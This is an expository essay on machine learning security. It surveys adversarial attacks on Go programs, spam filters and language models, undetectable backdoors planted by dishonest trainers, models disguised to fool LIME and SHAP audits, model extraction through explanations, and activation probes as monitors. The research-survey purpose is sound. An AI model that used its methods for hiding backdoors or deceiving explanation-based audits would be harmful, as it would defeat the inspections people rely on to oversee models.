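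Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably safer. On a task of judging film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on a task of spotting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters resisted the attack less well than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were no safer than smaller ones on the spam task either, despite the large amount of text they were all trained on.

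Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same level of protection, but they used more computation. No model reliably resisted the same kind of attack when the added tokens came at the start of the text instead of the end.

Howe and colleagues also found that at every model size they tested, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it.

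Later evidence fits parts of this forecast. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger language models take more computation to attack but do not necessarily become harder to jailbreak by the same amount. OpenAI saw successful prompt injections fall sharply in 2026 after training against an automated attacker, not on ordinary text alone. Neither result settles whether defence now takes fewer resources than attack.

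### A Go program with plenty of data

Go is perhaps the most favourable case for the data argument. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free Go program, learns by playing against itself, so only computing time limits how many games it can learn from, and the rules determine who won each one. It plays far better than any human. Its opponent in training also always plays to win, which one might expect to expose its weaknesses.

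In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would play in any position, but could not see its weights. It learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

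They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, and it also beat the original version.

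KataGo's strength depends on how far it searches before each move, which researchers measure in visits. At 4,096 visits, where it plays well above the best human level, KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, where a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

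### Three defences and a reply

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent, to start from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The program soon stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences, by training new adversaries against each.

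Another defence had nine rounds, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. For the remaining defence, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual design. The table shows how the new adversaries did.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
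|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by an adversary from outside the contest | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the contest's last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for practice from ring positions are for different versions of KataGo. In the new trick, the adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

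The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But training the adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program.

Defenders of the data argument can reply that KataGo had many games but too little variety. It always faced an opponent that shared its habits and blind spots, so it was unlikely to explore the positions in which it later lost. On this view, more games of the same kind would not fix the gap in coverage.

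Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine-round contest, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would allow training on a far wider variety. Training against a population of different opponents might also help.

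The experiments count against a simple version of this reply, though it is plausible. After nine rounds of ring attacks, the program still lost to another kind of ring. People who know the trick find all these variants about equally easy to handle. The program had therefore not learned the general idea from the many examples it was given, and its failure depended on how it learned as well as on its data. Go also has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no dataset can cover them all.

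The proposed remedy is to run programs that search for weaknesses and train the model on what they find, which is security work. This produces more data, but ordinary play would not have supplied it.

### The risk of relying on data

A program that learns by playing itself can, in principle, do without examples from strangers. Most models need them, and this creates a risk that grows as they are trained on more data. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the more a model learns from its data, the more the people who supply the data can influence it.

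Suppose an intrusion detector learns the usual number of failed logins per day. Its engineers begin with their own estimate and give it as much weight as k days of records. The detector then averages in n days of real records. If an attacker adds Δ failed logins on m of those days, the detector's estimate moves by

mΔ / (k + n).

If the attacker inflates 10 of 100 days of records by 500 failed logins each, the estimate rises by 50 when the engineers' own figure has no weight, but by only 5 when that figure counts as much as 900 days of records. This weight reduces the influence of honest users' data as well as the attacker's. If honest users' failed logins rise by 50 a day, the estimate also rises by only 5, and the detector will raise false alarms for a long time.

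More records can help without this drawback. With 1,000 days of records, no weight on the engineers' figure and the same 10 inflated days, the estimate again rises by only 5. But this works only if the attacker's share of the data shrinks. An attacker who controls a tenth of the records moves the estimate by 50, however many records there are. Even a shrinking share may be enough for a backdoor, since 250 poisoned documents worked on language models of very different sizes. Developers who gather text or pictures more widely to cover rare cases also take in material from more people they know nothing about.

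## Would understanding a model make it secure?

The researchers who beat KataGo found its weakness by training another program to search for one, not by reading the network's weights. Cases like this support the argument that developers who understood a model could find and repair its flaws before attackers used them.

Understanding a model may not make it secure. Attackers may beat a model that everyone understands, even the most thorough inspection may miss a flaw, and developers may find a flaw they can't remove. Understanding also does nothing to stop someone from flipping a bit in memory or solving for a filter's weights, so it is most likely to help against crafted inputs and hidden backdoors.

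### Filters that anyone can read

A linear spam filter is about as readable as a model can be. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked two of them, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each was a weighted sum, like the filter with 57 inputs, but used nearly 290,000 words and other features.

The naive Bayes filter learns each weight separately, from how often a word appears in spam and in good mail. The logistic regression filter adjusts all its weights together, and it was more accurate. When both filters were set to misfile 10 per cent of good mail, logistic regression missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes.

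A spammer can get past either filter by adding words that are typical of good mail. To compare the filters, the researchers rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for logistic regression. In logistic regression, the more accurate filter, one word could therefore move the median blocked message nearly two-thirds of the way to the threshold.

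Spammers who cannot see the weights or test the filter have to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already adding them. Words that were much more common in news reports or online discussions than in spam worked better, and fewer than 150 of them got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

Spammers who can send test messages do even better. They start with a good message and change it one word at a time into a spam message until the filter blocks it. The filter only barely classifies this message as spam, so adding a single good word will usually let it through. They can then add each word in the dictionary to the message in turn and keep the words that get it through. With more tests, they can also rank the good words by strength.

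| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Being able to read the filters helped the researchers. Logistic regression's large negative weights suggested that it would be easier to fool, and it was, once attackers could find the words with those weights. But attackers could still defeat these simple, well-understood filters with a few dozen words.

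### A network built around readable concepts

A more recent experiment favours interpretability. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied neural networks that rate the emotions in film music, such as tension and tenderness. Their interpretable network first estimates seven qualities that a musician would recognise, including melodiousness and dissonance. It then calculates each emotion's rating as a weighted sum of the seven, so a listener can see which qualities led to it.

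The researchers compared the interpretable network with two ordinary ones. One had the same structure, including a layer of seven numbers, but the researchers hadn't trained those numbers to mean anything. They trained each network ten times from different starting weights and attacked it by following the gradient, with tight limits on how much the recording could change. The attacks increased the ordinary networks' errors far more than the interpretable network's. The interpretable network resisted the attacks about as well as networks with adversarial training.

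The interpretable network also lost about as much ordinary accuracy as the adversarially trained ones. The correlation between its predicted and true ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.66 or 0.67 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.70 and 0.73 for the ordinary ones.

This result comes from one model and one task, as Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge. The interpretable network was also trained on musicians' ratings of the seven qualities, which the other networks never received, and this may explain some of its advantage. Only its last step is interpretable, because an ordinary, opaque network still turns the sound into the seven qualities.

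The attackers in the two experiments also had different powers. A spammer could add any word, including the ones the filter trusted most, but the attack on the music network could make only tiny changes to a recording, which may barely affect a quality like melodiousness. Readable concepts can therefore help when, unlike the words in an email, they are hard for the attacker to change.

### Features that overlap

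Another possibility is that the same property makes networks both hard to read and easy to fool. Interpretability researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A layer with 512 neurons has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, some directions will not be at right angles, and activating one feature will slightly activate others, which is called superposition.

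Superposition makes neurons hard to read, because each one responds to several unrelated features. It usually does little harm to the network's answers, because an ordinary input activates only a few features at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If a photograph activates three of those features with a strength of 1, the target feature receives a false signal of

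3 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.15.

The network can learn to ignore any signal below, say, 0.2. But an attacker can push all 100 features by just 0.1 each, which gives

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

That is well above the threshold, although no single feature has changed much. The attacker gains by coordinating many small changes, as with the input pixels of a linear model, but here the changes add up inside the network.

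Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed this link between superposition and attacks in 2022 and demonstrated it in very small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated the experiment with stronger attacks. The networks had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature appeared more rarely, the networks represented more features and generally became easier to attack, but a network became less vulnerable for a while when it arranged its features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

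Gorton and Lewis also tested the link in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features the small networks packed into each dimension. In one pair they compared, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Nobody can count the features of a full-sized network directly. For ResNet-18, a common image network, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned features. Overlap between features should make this harder, and the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack pushes many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

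These measurements are indirect. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet-18 and test whether that made the network more robust, so they could not say how much of its weakness superposition explains.

### Enough to cause attacks, but not the only cause

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a simple task to isolate the effect of overlap between features. A network received pieces of evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most total evidence. Because the researchers could recalculate the right answer after any change to the input, they could tell whether an attack had fooled the network or had changed the correct class.

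When the network had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every strength tested. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed a formula based on the overlaps. To move an input from class j to class k, the best change is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the table of weights that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that represent the two classes. The attacks that a gradient search found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

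The overlaps also help explain why an attack on one model often works on another. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between networks when the training data let each network arrange its classes freely, compared with 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Overlap explained attacks less well in image networks with more dimensions. In one attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car, the network's score for "ship" also rose and its score for "horse" fell. If overlap causes the attacks, it should predict these side effects. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the researchers limited the network to two dimensions for representing CIFAR-10's ten categories, but only 0.16 when they allowed ten dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, and overlap between the final categories explained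 little of their pattern.

A network may not use all its dimensions, so having plenty isn't always enough. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, can leave a network using only a few. In a network with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions carrying most of the information from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable.

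### Robust networks do not always have fewer features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activity, then calculated the effective number of features as

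F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the other three for 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training lowered F when the task was hard or the network was small. F fell by as much as 60 per cent with ten categories of image, but rose to as much as twice its original value with two. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many. A network with spare capacity can apparently become more robust by adding features.

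These results rule out the simple prediction, but superposition may still be a cause. The effective number of features doesn't show which overlaps an attacker can use. Gorton and Lewis found that some of their small networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, and suspect that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. The count also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count to compare networks rather than as a literal number of features.

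Two papers by the independent researcher Adam Elimadi examine what adversarial training removes and whether the resulting models are easier to understand. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 that were a thirtieth as strong. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at two of them. This fits the account that robust models give up useful but fragile patterns, although features this weak are easy to drop.

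The other paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), concerns GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained one copy further on ordinary text and another, the robust copy, on the same text with attacks. Both could complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The robust copy used 26 per cent fewer features at the relevant points in the sentence.

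Elimadi then looked for the circuit, the set of internal connections responsible for this ability. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 connections were needed to reproduce a given share of its performance. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the numbers are approximate.

| Performance reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
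| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A nearly complete account of the robust model was much shorter than one of the ordinary model, but a rough account was no shorter. Security may require a nearly complete account, because an attacker can exploit behaviour that a rough one leaves out.

### Why robust models have clearer gradients

Adversarial training makes saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, easier to read. These maps show which pixels matter most to a network's output, and researchers often calculate them from the gradient. An ordinary network's map often looks like scattered noise, while an adversarially trained network's map is mostly blank, and the remaining pixels tend to follow the object.

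A linear model shows why. Its gradient is its list of weights, so a pixel disappears from the map when its weight is zero. Adversarial training removes the weight on a pixel if an attacker could use that pixel to hurt the model more than the pixel helps it, while ordinary training keeps the weight.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. They analysed a form of training closely related to adversarial training, as the numbers of examples and neurons grow and the attacker's limit shrinks towards zero. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss on ordinary inputs, it favours those that keep two quantities small: the complexity of the network and the average of

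|∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + … + |∂f/∂x_d|,

where each term measures how strongly the output f responds to one pixel. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to push many of the terms to zero or close to it, which leaves those parts of the map blank.

Here the security measure makes the model easier to explain, and the developers did not need to understand the model to apply it. Hoedt and colleagues cite experiments in the other direction, in which training for interpretable gradients made models more robust. A method that makes the output respond less to small changes in the input also limits what an attacker can do with them, even if the method was designed for another purpose.

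A clear map doesn't show that a model is safe, because a backdoor may respond only to a trigger that the picture doesn't contain.

### Flaws that no feasible inspection can find

Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor and secretly sells applicants a way to get any loan approved by altering minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asks whether the bank could discover the backdoor by examining the model.

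They defined the problem as follows. Honest training produces a model h. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has a weaker version, in which the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, and a stronger one, in which the inspector can also read every weight.

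The researchers proved a result for each version. When the inspector can only send inputs, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone create new ones.

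For an inspector who can read the weights, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. The inspector may also see the training data. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Another assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern involving only a few of a dataset's many measurements, a problem called sparse PCA.

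These theorems also limit what anyone can learn by testing for robustness. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it apart from the original.

Several 2026 papers extend the results. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved that backdoors can be undetectable in already trained image classifiers with many layers, if sparse PCA is computationally hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proves its result only for an idealised case. It says that a full proof for its modern networks would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

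Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has fixed random weights and compresses n input numbers to m.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink distances too much.
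- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The probability distributions of honest and backdoored models then differ by at most √(m/n), up to slowly growing factors. This backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair of inputs without the key. An ordinary adversarial example instead makes similar inputs produce different outputs.

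Honest models of this type contain such pairs too, but the dishonest trainer knows where one is when nobody else can find it. Because the trainer has not added a visible fault, an inspector who compared the dishonest model with an honest one would notice almost no difference.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. The backdoor's owner therefore gains little from it, even though it is hard to detect.

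Whether a failure could remain after people fully understood a model depends on what "fully" means. If full understanding includes knowing every input that triggers bad behaviour, then by definition no flaw could stay hidden. But for the models in these theorems, nobody could reach that understanding in a feasible amount of time. Interpretability tools also have to run in a feasible amount of time, so the theorems apply to them, including tools that nobody has invented yet.

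The theorems concern models that a dishonest trainer has deliberately altered, so they do not show that all flaws are hidden in this way. An accidental mistake may be much easier to find. A company that trains its own model avoids this danger if it can trust its staff and its software, including the random number generator.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. One of the researchers behind the 2022 theorems, Or Zamir, compared this to people washing their hands without checking for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea, starting from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

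Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around after reaching some maximum, like the hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs, and nobody knows which. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for three results:

1. x + u
2. y − u
3. The sum of the first two results

The random number cancels, so the final result is x + y if all three answers are right. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After enough repetitions, this result is almost certain to be right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

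A similar method can work for a model if the right answers follow a suitable pattern. The defender asks the model about random inputs related to the suspicious one, instead of the suspicious input itself, and combines the answers. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, and the model must be right on most ordinary inputs to have passed its accuracy test. The researchers proved that such methods work, without access to the model's weights, when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

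The defender is guaranteed essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor. These answers are accurate on average, but any one of them may be wrong. All of this depends on an assumption about the task, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or reading text meets it.

Randomised smoothing is less suitable because its noisy copies all lie close to the suspicious input. An attacker who has chosen a target in advance can corrupt the model's answers throughout that small region, making the vote wrong. The 2022 paper proved that smoothing can neutralise backdoors that rely on small enough changes, but a trainer who knows how much noise the defender will use can design a backdoor that relies on larger ones.

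### When knowing the flaw is not enough

Lowd and Meek understood exactly why their spam filters failed but still had no easy way to fix them. They retrained the logistic regression filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then had to add 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Even smaller weights might have helped more, while making the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

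They considered two other remedies and expected both to fail. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could copy paragraphs from the web that contain the words they need. It could also give some random wrong answers to confuse spammers who send test messages, but they could send more and average out the errors.

Superposition may present a similar choice. Gorton and Lewis point out that it lets a network behave like a much larger one. If it is the main cause of adversarial examples, a developer who removes it to make the model secure will lose some of that extra capacity. Understanding the cause would help the developer predict this loss but wouldn't prevent it.

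Further training is a common way to repair a model, but a dishonest trainer can also stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, whatever loss function the new owner uses. An owner who knew about the backdoor would have to replace the network or repair it some other way.

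Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, attacks that added up to 100 words to each message got between 63 and nearly 100 per cent of previously blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the attack. The researchers then retrained the filters with 5,000 more messages in which the spam contained such words, weighting these more heavily than the original 500,000. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, and they did almost as well as before on unaltered spam.

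This remedy didn't require anyone to read the weights, because the filters learned from the attacked messages which words to stop relying on. It works only until spammers find new words, and the researchers said they could only assume, and hope, that the filters would learn faster than spammers could find them.

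## Interpretability tools as targets and as defences

Lowd and Meek could read their spam filters' weights directly. For a more complex model, people usually depend on an explanation method, a procedure that reports which parts of an input affected an output. A bank might use one to show a regulator that its loan model does not use race. If the model does use race, the bank has a reason to fool the method, and it controls the model that the method examines.

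### A biased model that passes inspection

LIME and SHAP are two popular explanation methods. They need no access to the weights, and they explain one decision at a time:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Ask the model for its answer to each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to those answers, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.
4. Report the inputs with the largest weights as the ones that mattered.

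In symbols, they look for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, the x′ are the altered copies, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses.

LIME can make altered copies of a case by adding random noise to every number, and SHAP makes them by replacing some of the numbers with typical values from other records. Many of these copies describe people who could not exist, such as a defendant with 1.3 previous arrests. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest owner can build a model that recognises these copies and answers them differently from real cases.

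They began with a biased model f that judged people only by race or sex. They combined it with a harmless model ψ, which used something unrelated, and a detector trained to tell real records from altered copies:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise.

The disguised model uses the biased model to make decisions about real people and the harmless model to answer most queries from LIME and SHAP. The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often race or sex was no longer ranked as the most important input, and how often the disguised model made the same decision as the biased one on real records.

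| Records | Method | Explanations that hid the bias | Biased decisions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Communities | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| Defendants | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool because its copies keep some of the original values and so look more like real records. Fooling it also changed up to a quarter of the real decisions, which was a drawback for the dishonest owner. A disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, so a regulator could benefit from not announcing which method it will use.

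These models gave one answer to every Black defendant and the other to everyone else, so the regulator could also detect the bias without any explanation method, simply by counting real decisions by race. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way.

### Changing the explanation but not the answer

An outsider can also attack an explanation by changing the input. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a finding by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues that a change too small to see can drastically alter an image model's saliency map without changing the model's answer. Slack and colleagues cite later work in which attackers could make the saliency map show whatever they liked.

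This is possible because many saliency maps come from the gradient, which can change sharply where the output barely changes. Suppose a model has a single input x and the output

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.001 · sin(1000x).

The second term is a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.001, but it is steep enough to change the sign of the gradient, which is 0.5 + cos(1000x). When x rises from 0 to 0.00314, the output rises by only 0.0016, while the gradient falls from 1.5 to −0.5. An explanation based on the gradient would now show the input lowering the output instead of raising it.

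Chen and colleagues propose training a network so that neither its answers nor its saliency maps change much under attack. They also penalise maps that highlight the wrong part of the picture, because a stable map can still show that the model relies on the background. They report that training takes 16 per cent longer than with competing methods.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to make a model more robust. They look for inputs that LIME ranks highly but a more trustworthy reference model does not, inputs with very large gradients, and inputs whose LIME scores vary a lot between similar pictures. They then train the model further to reduce its dependence on these inputs. The developer here has no wish to deceive LIME, so the trick with the disguised model isn't a concern. The method also includes adversarial training, which the explanations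 guide but do not replace.

### Attacks on named concepts

The network that rated film music through seven named qualities is a concept bottleneck model. Sridhar (2026) argues in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* that the concepts in such models give an attacker a convenient target.

Sridhar trained such a model to recognise 15 species of bird. An ordinary network estimated 312 attributes of each photograph, such as beak shape or wing pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weighted sum of the attributes then gave each species a score.

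Because the last step is linear, an attacker can calculate the smallest change in the attributes that would turn species y into species t. If y leads by a margin m, the change is just over

δ = m · (wₜ − wᵧ) / ‖wₜ − wᵧ‖²,

where wₜ and wᵧ are the two species' lists of weights and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the margin is 1 and the weights differ by 0.5 on 16 attributes. The attacker needs to move each of these by only 0.125. If the weights differed on just one attribute, by 2, the attacker would have to move that attribute by 0.5, which a person would be more likely to notice.

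Without a defence, the model classified 72.2 per cent of photographs correctly, and the measured change needed to fool it was 0.46. Sridhar added a penalty during training to increase this figure. One setting raised it to 14.3, with an accuracy of 70.2 per cent. Another raised it to 4,249, but accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent. The paper's abstract reports a figure of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 per cent, but these results come from different settings.

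The larger figure can't be an ordinary distance either. Two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. The model gives different answers for different birds, so replacing one bird's attributes with another's must be enough to change the answer.

These figures also concern changes to the attributes, whereas a real attacker would have to change the photograph. Sridhar proves that changing the attributes by a given amount requires changing the pixels by at least that amount divided by L, the fastest rate at which the attributes can respond to the pixels. In a fragile network L may be very large, so the proof alone guarantees little. The paper illustrates pixel attacks with two photographs of albatrosses, which fooled the undefended model but not the defended one.

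So the experiment doesn't establish that named concepts make a model easier to fool, and the result from the music network suggests the opposite. Sridhar argues more convincingly that an attack on the concepts can change the answer and the explanation together. If an attacker suppresses the concept "irregular border" in a picture of a skin cancer, the doctor sees a benign diagnosis and an explanation that supports it.

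### What explanations give away

An accurate explanation can also help a thief copy a model. Copying the 57-input spam filter from its scores alone took 58 queries. If the owner also explains each score by returning its gradient, one query is enough, because the gradient is the list of weights and the constant can be calculated from the score.

Explaining the probability of spam instead of the score does not help. The gradient for input i is then

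p · (1 − p) · wᵢ,

and the thief knows p. For a message of 57 zeros, p is 0.378, so p(1 − p) is 0.235. If the explanation gives 0.470 for "free", the thief divides by 0.235 and gets the weight of 2.

The owner could report only the three words that contributed most to each score. The thief could then send three words per message and would need 57 / 3 = 19 queries. Rounding the numbers would make both the copy and the explanation less exact.

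A thief can't recover a neural network's weights this easily, because its gradient describes only its behaviour near one input. But a gradient explanation for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the model's answer may contain only one. LIME and SHAP reveal less in principle, because customers can calculate their explanations from the model's ordinary answers. A company that supplies these explanations only reduces the number of queries a thief needs.

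Explanations can also reveal whose records a model learned from. An explanation that lists similar past patients does this directly, since everyone on the list was in the training data. Gradients can leak membership less directly. Suppose the spam filter's owner hides the probability p and returns only a label and the gradient, in which every number is proportional to p(1 − p). If the filter's confidence is 99.9 per cent on a message it trained on and 80 per cent on a new one, p(1 − p) is about 0.001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Every number in the first gradient is then about 160 times smaller, so the attacker can recover the filter's confidence and use it for membership inference. In a large network, the size of the gradient depends on more than confidence, so the signal would be less clear.

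Differential privacy limits this second kind of leak, because its guarantee covers anything calculated from the finished model. The guarantee does not cover a list of similar patients, which the system has to look up in the original records.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability tools can also protect a model. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons whose activity averages 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats. With these averages as weights, a text that produces activity of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.825, and one that produces 0, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.07, so the first is more likely to be about cats.

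Developers run many conversations labelled harmful or harmless through a language model, record its activity and train the probe's weights on the recordings, much as they would train a spam filter. They don't have to understand what the model is calculating, as long as its activity differs between the two kinds of conversation.

A probe is cheap because the language model has already produced the activity. If a model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, a probe that reads all of them needs about

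2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

operations for each token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

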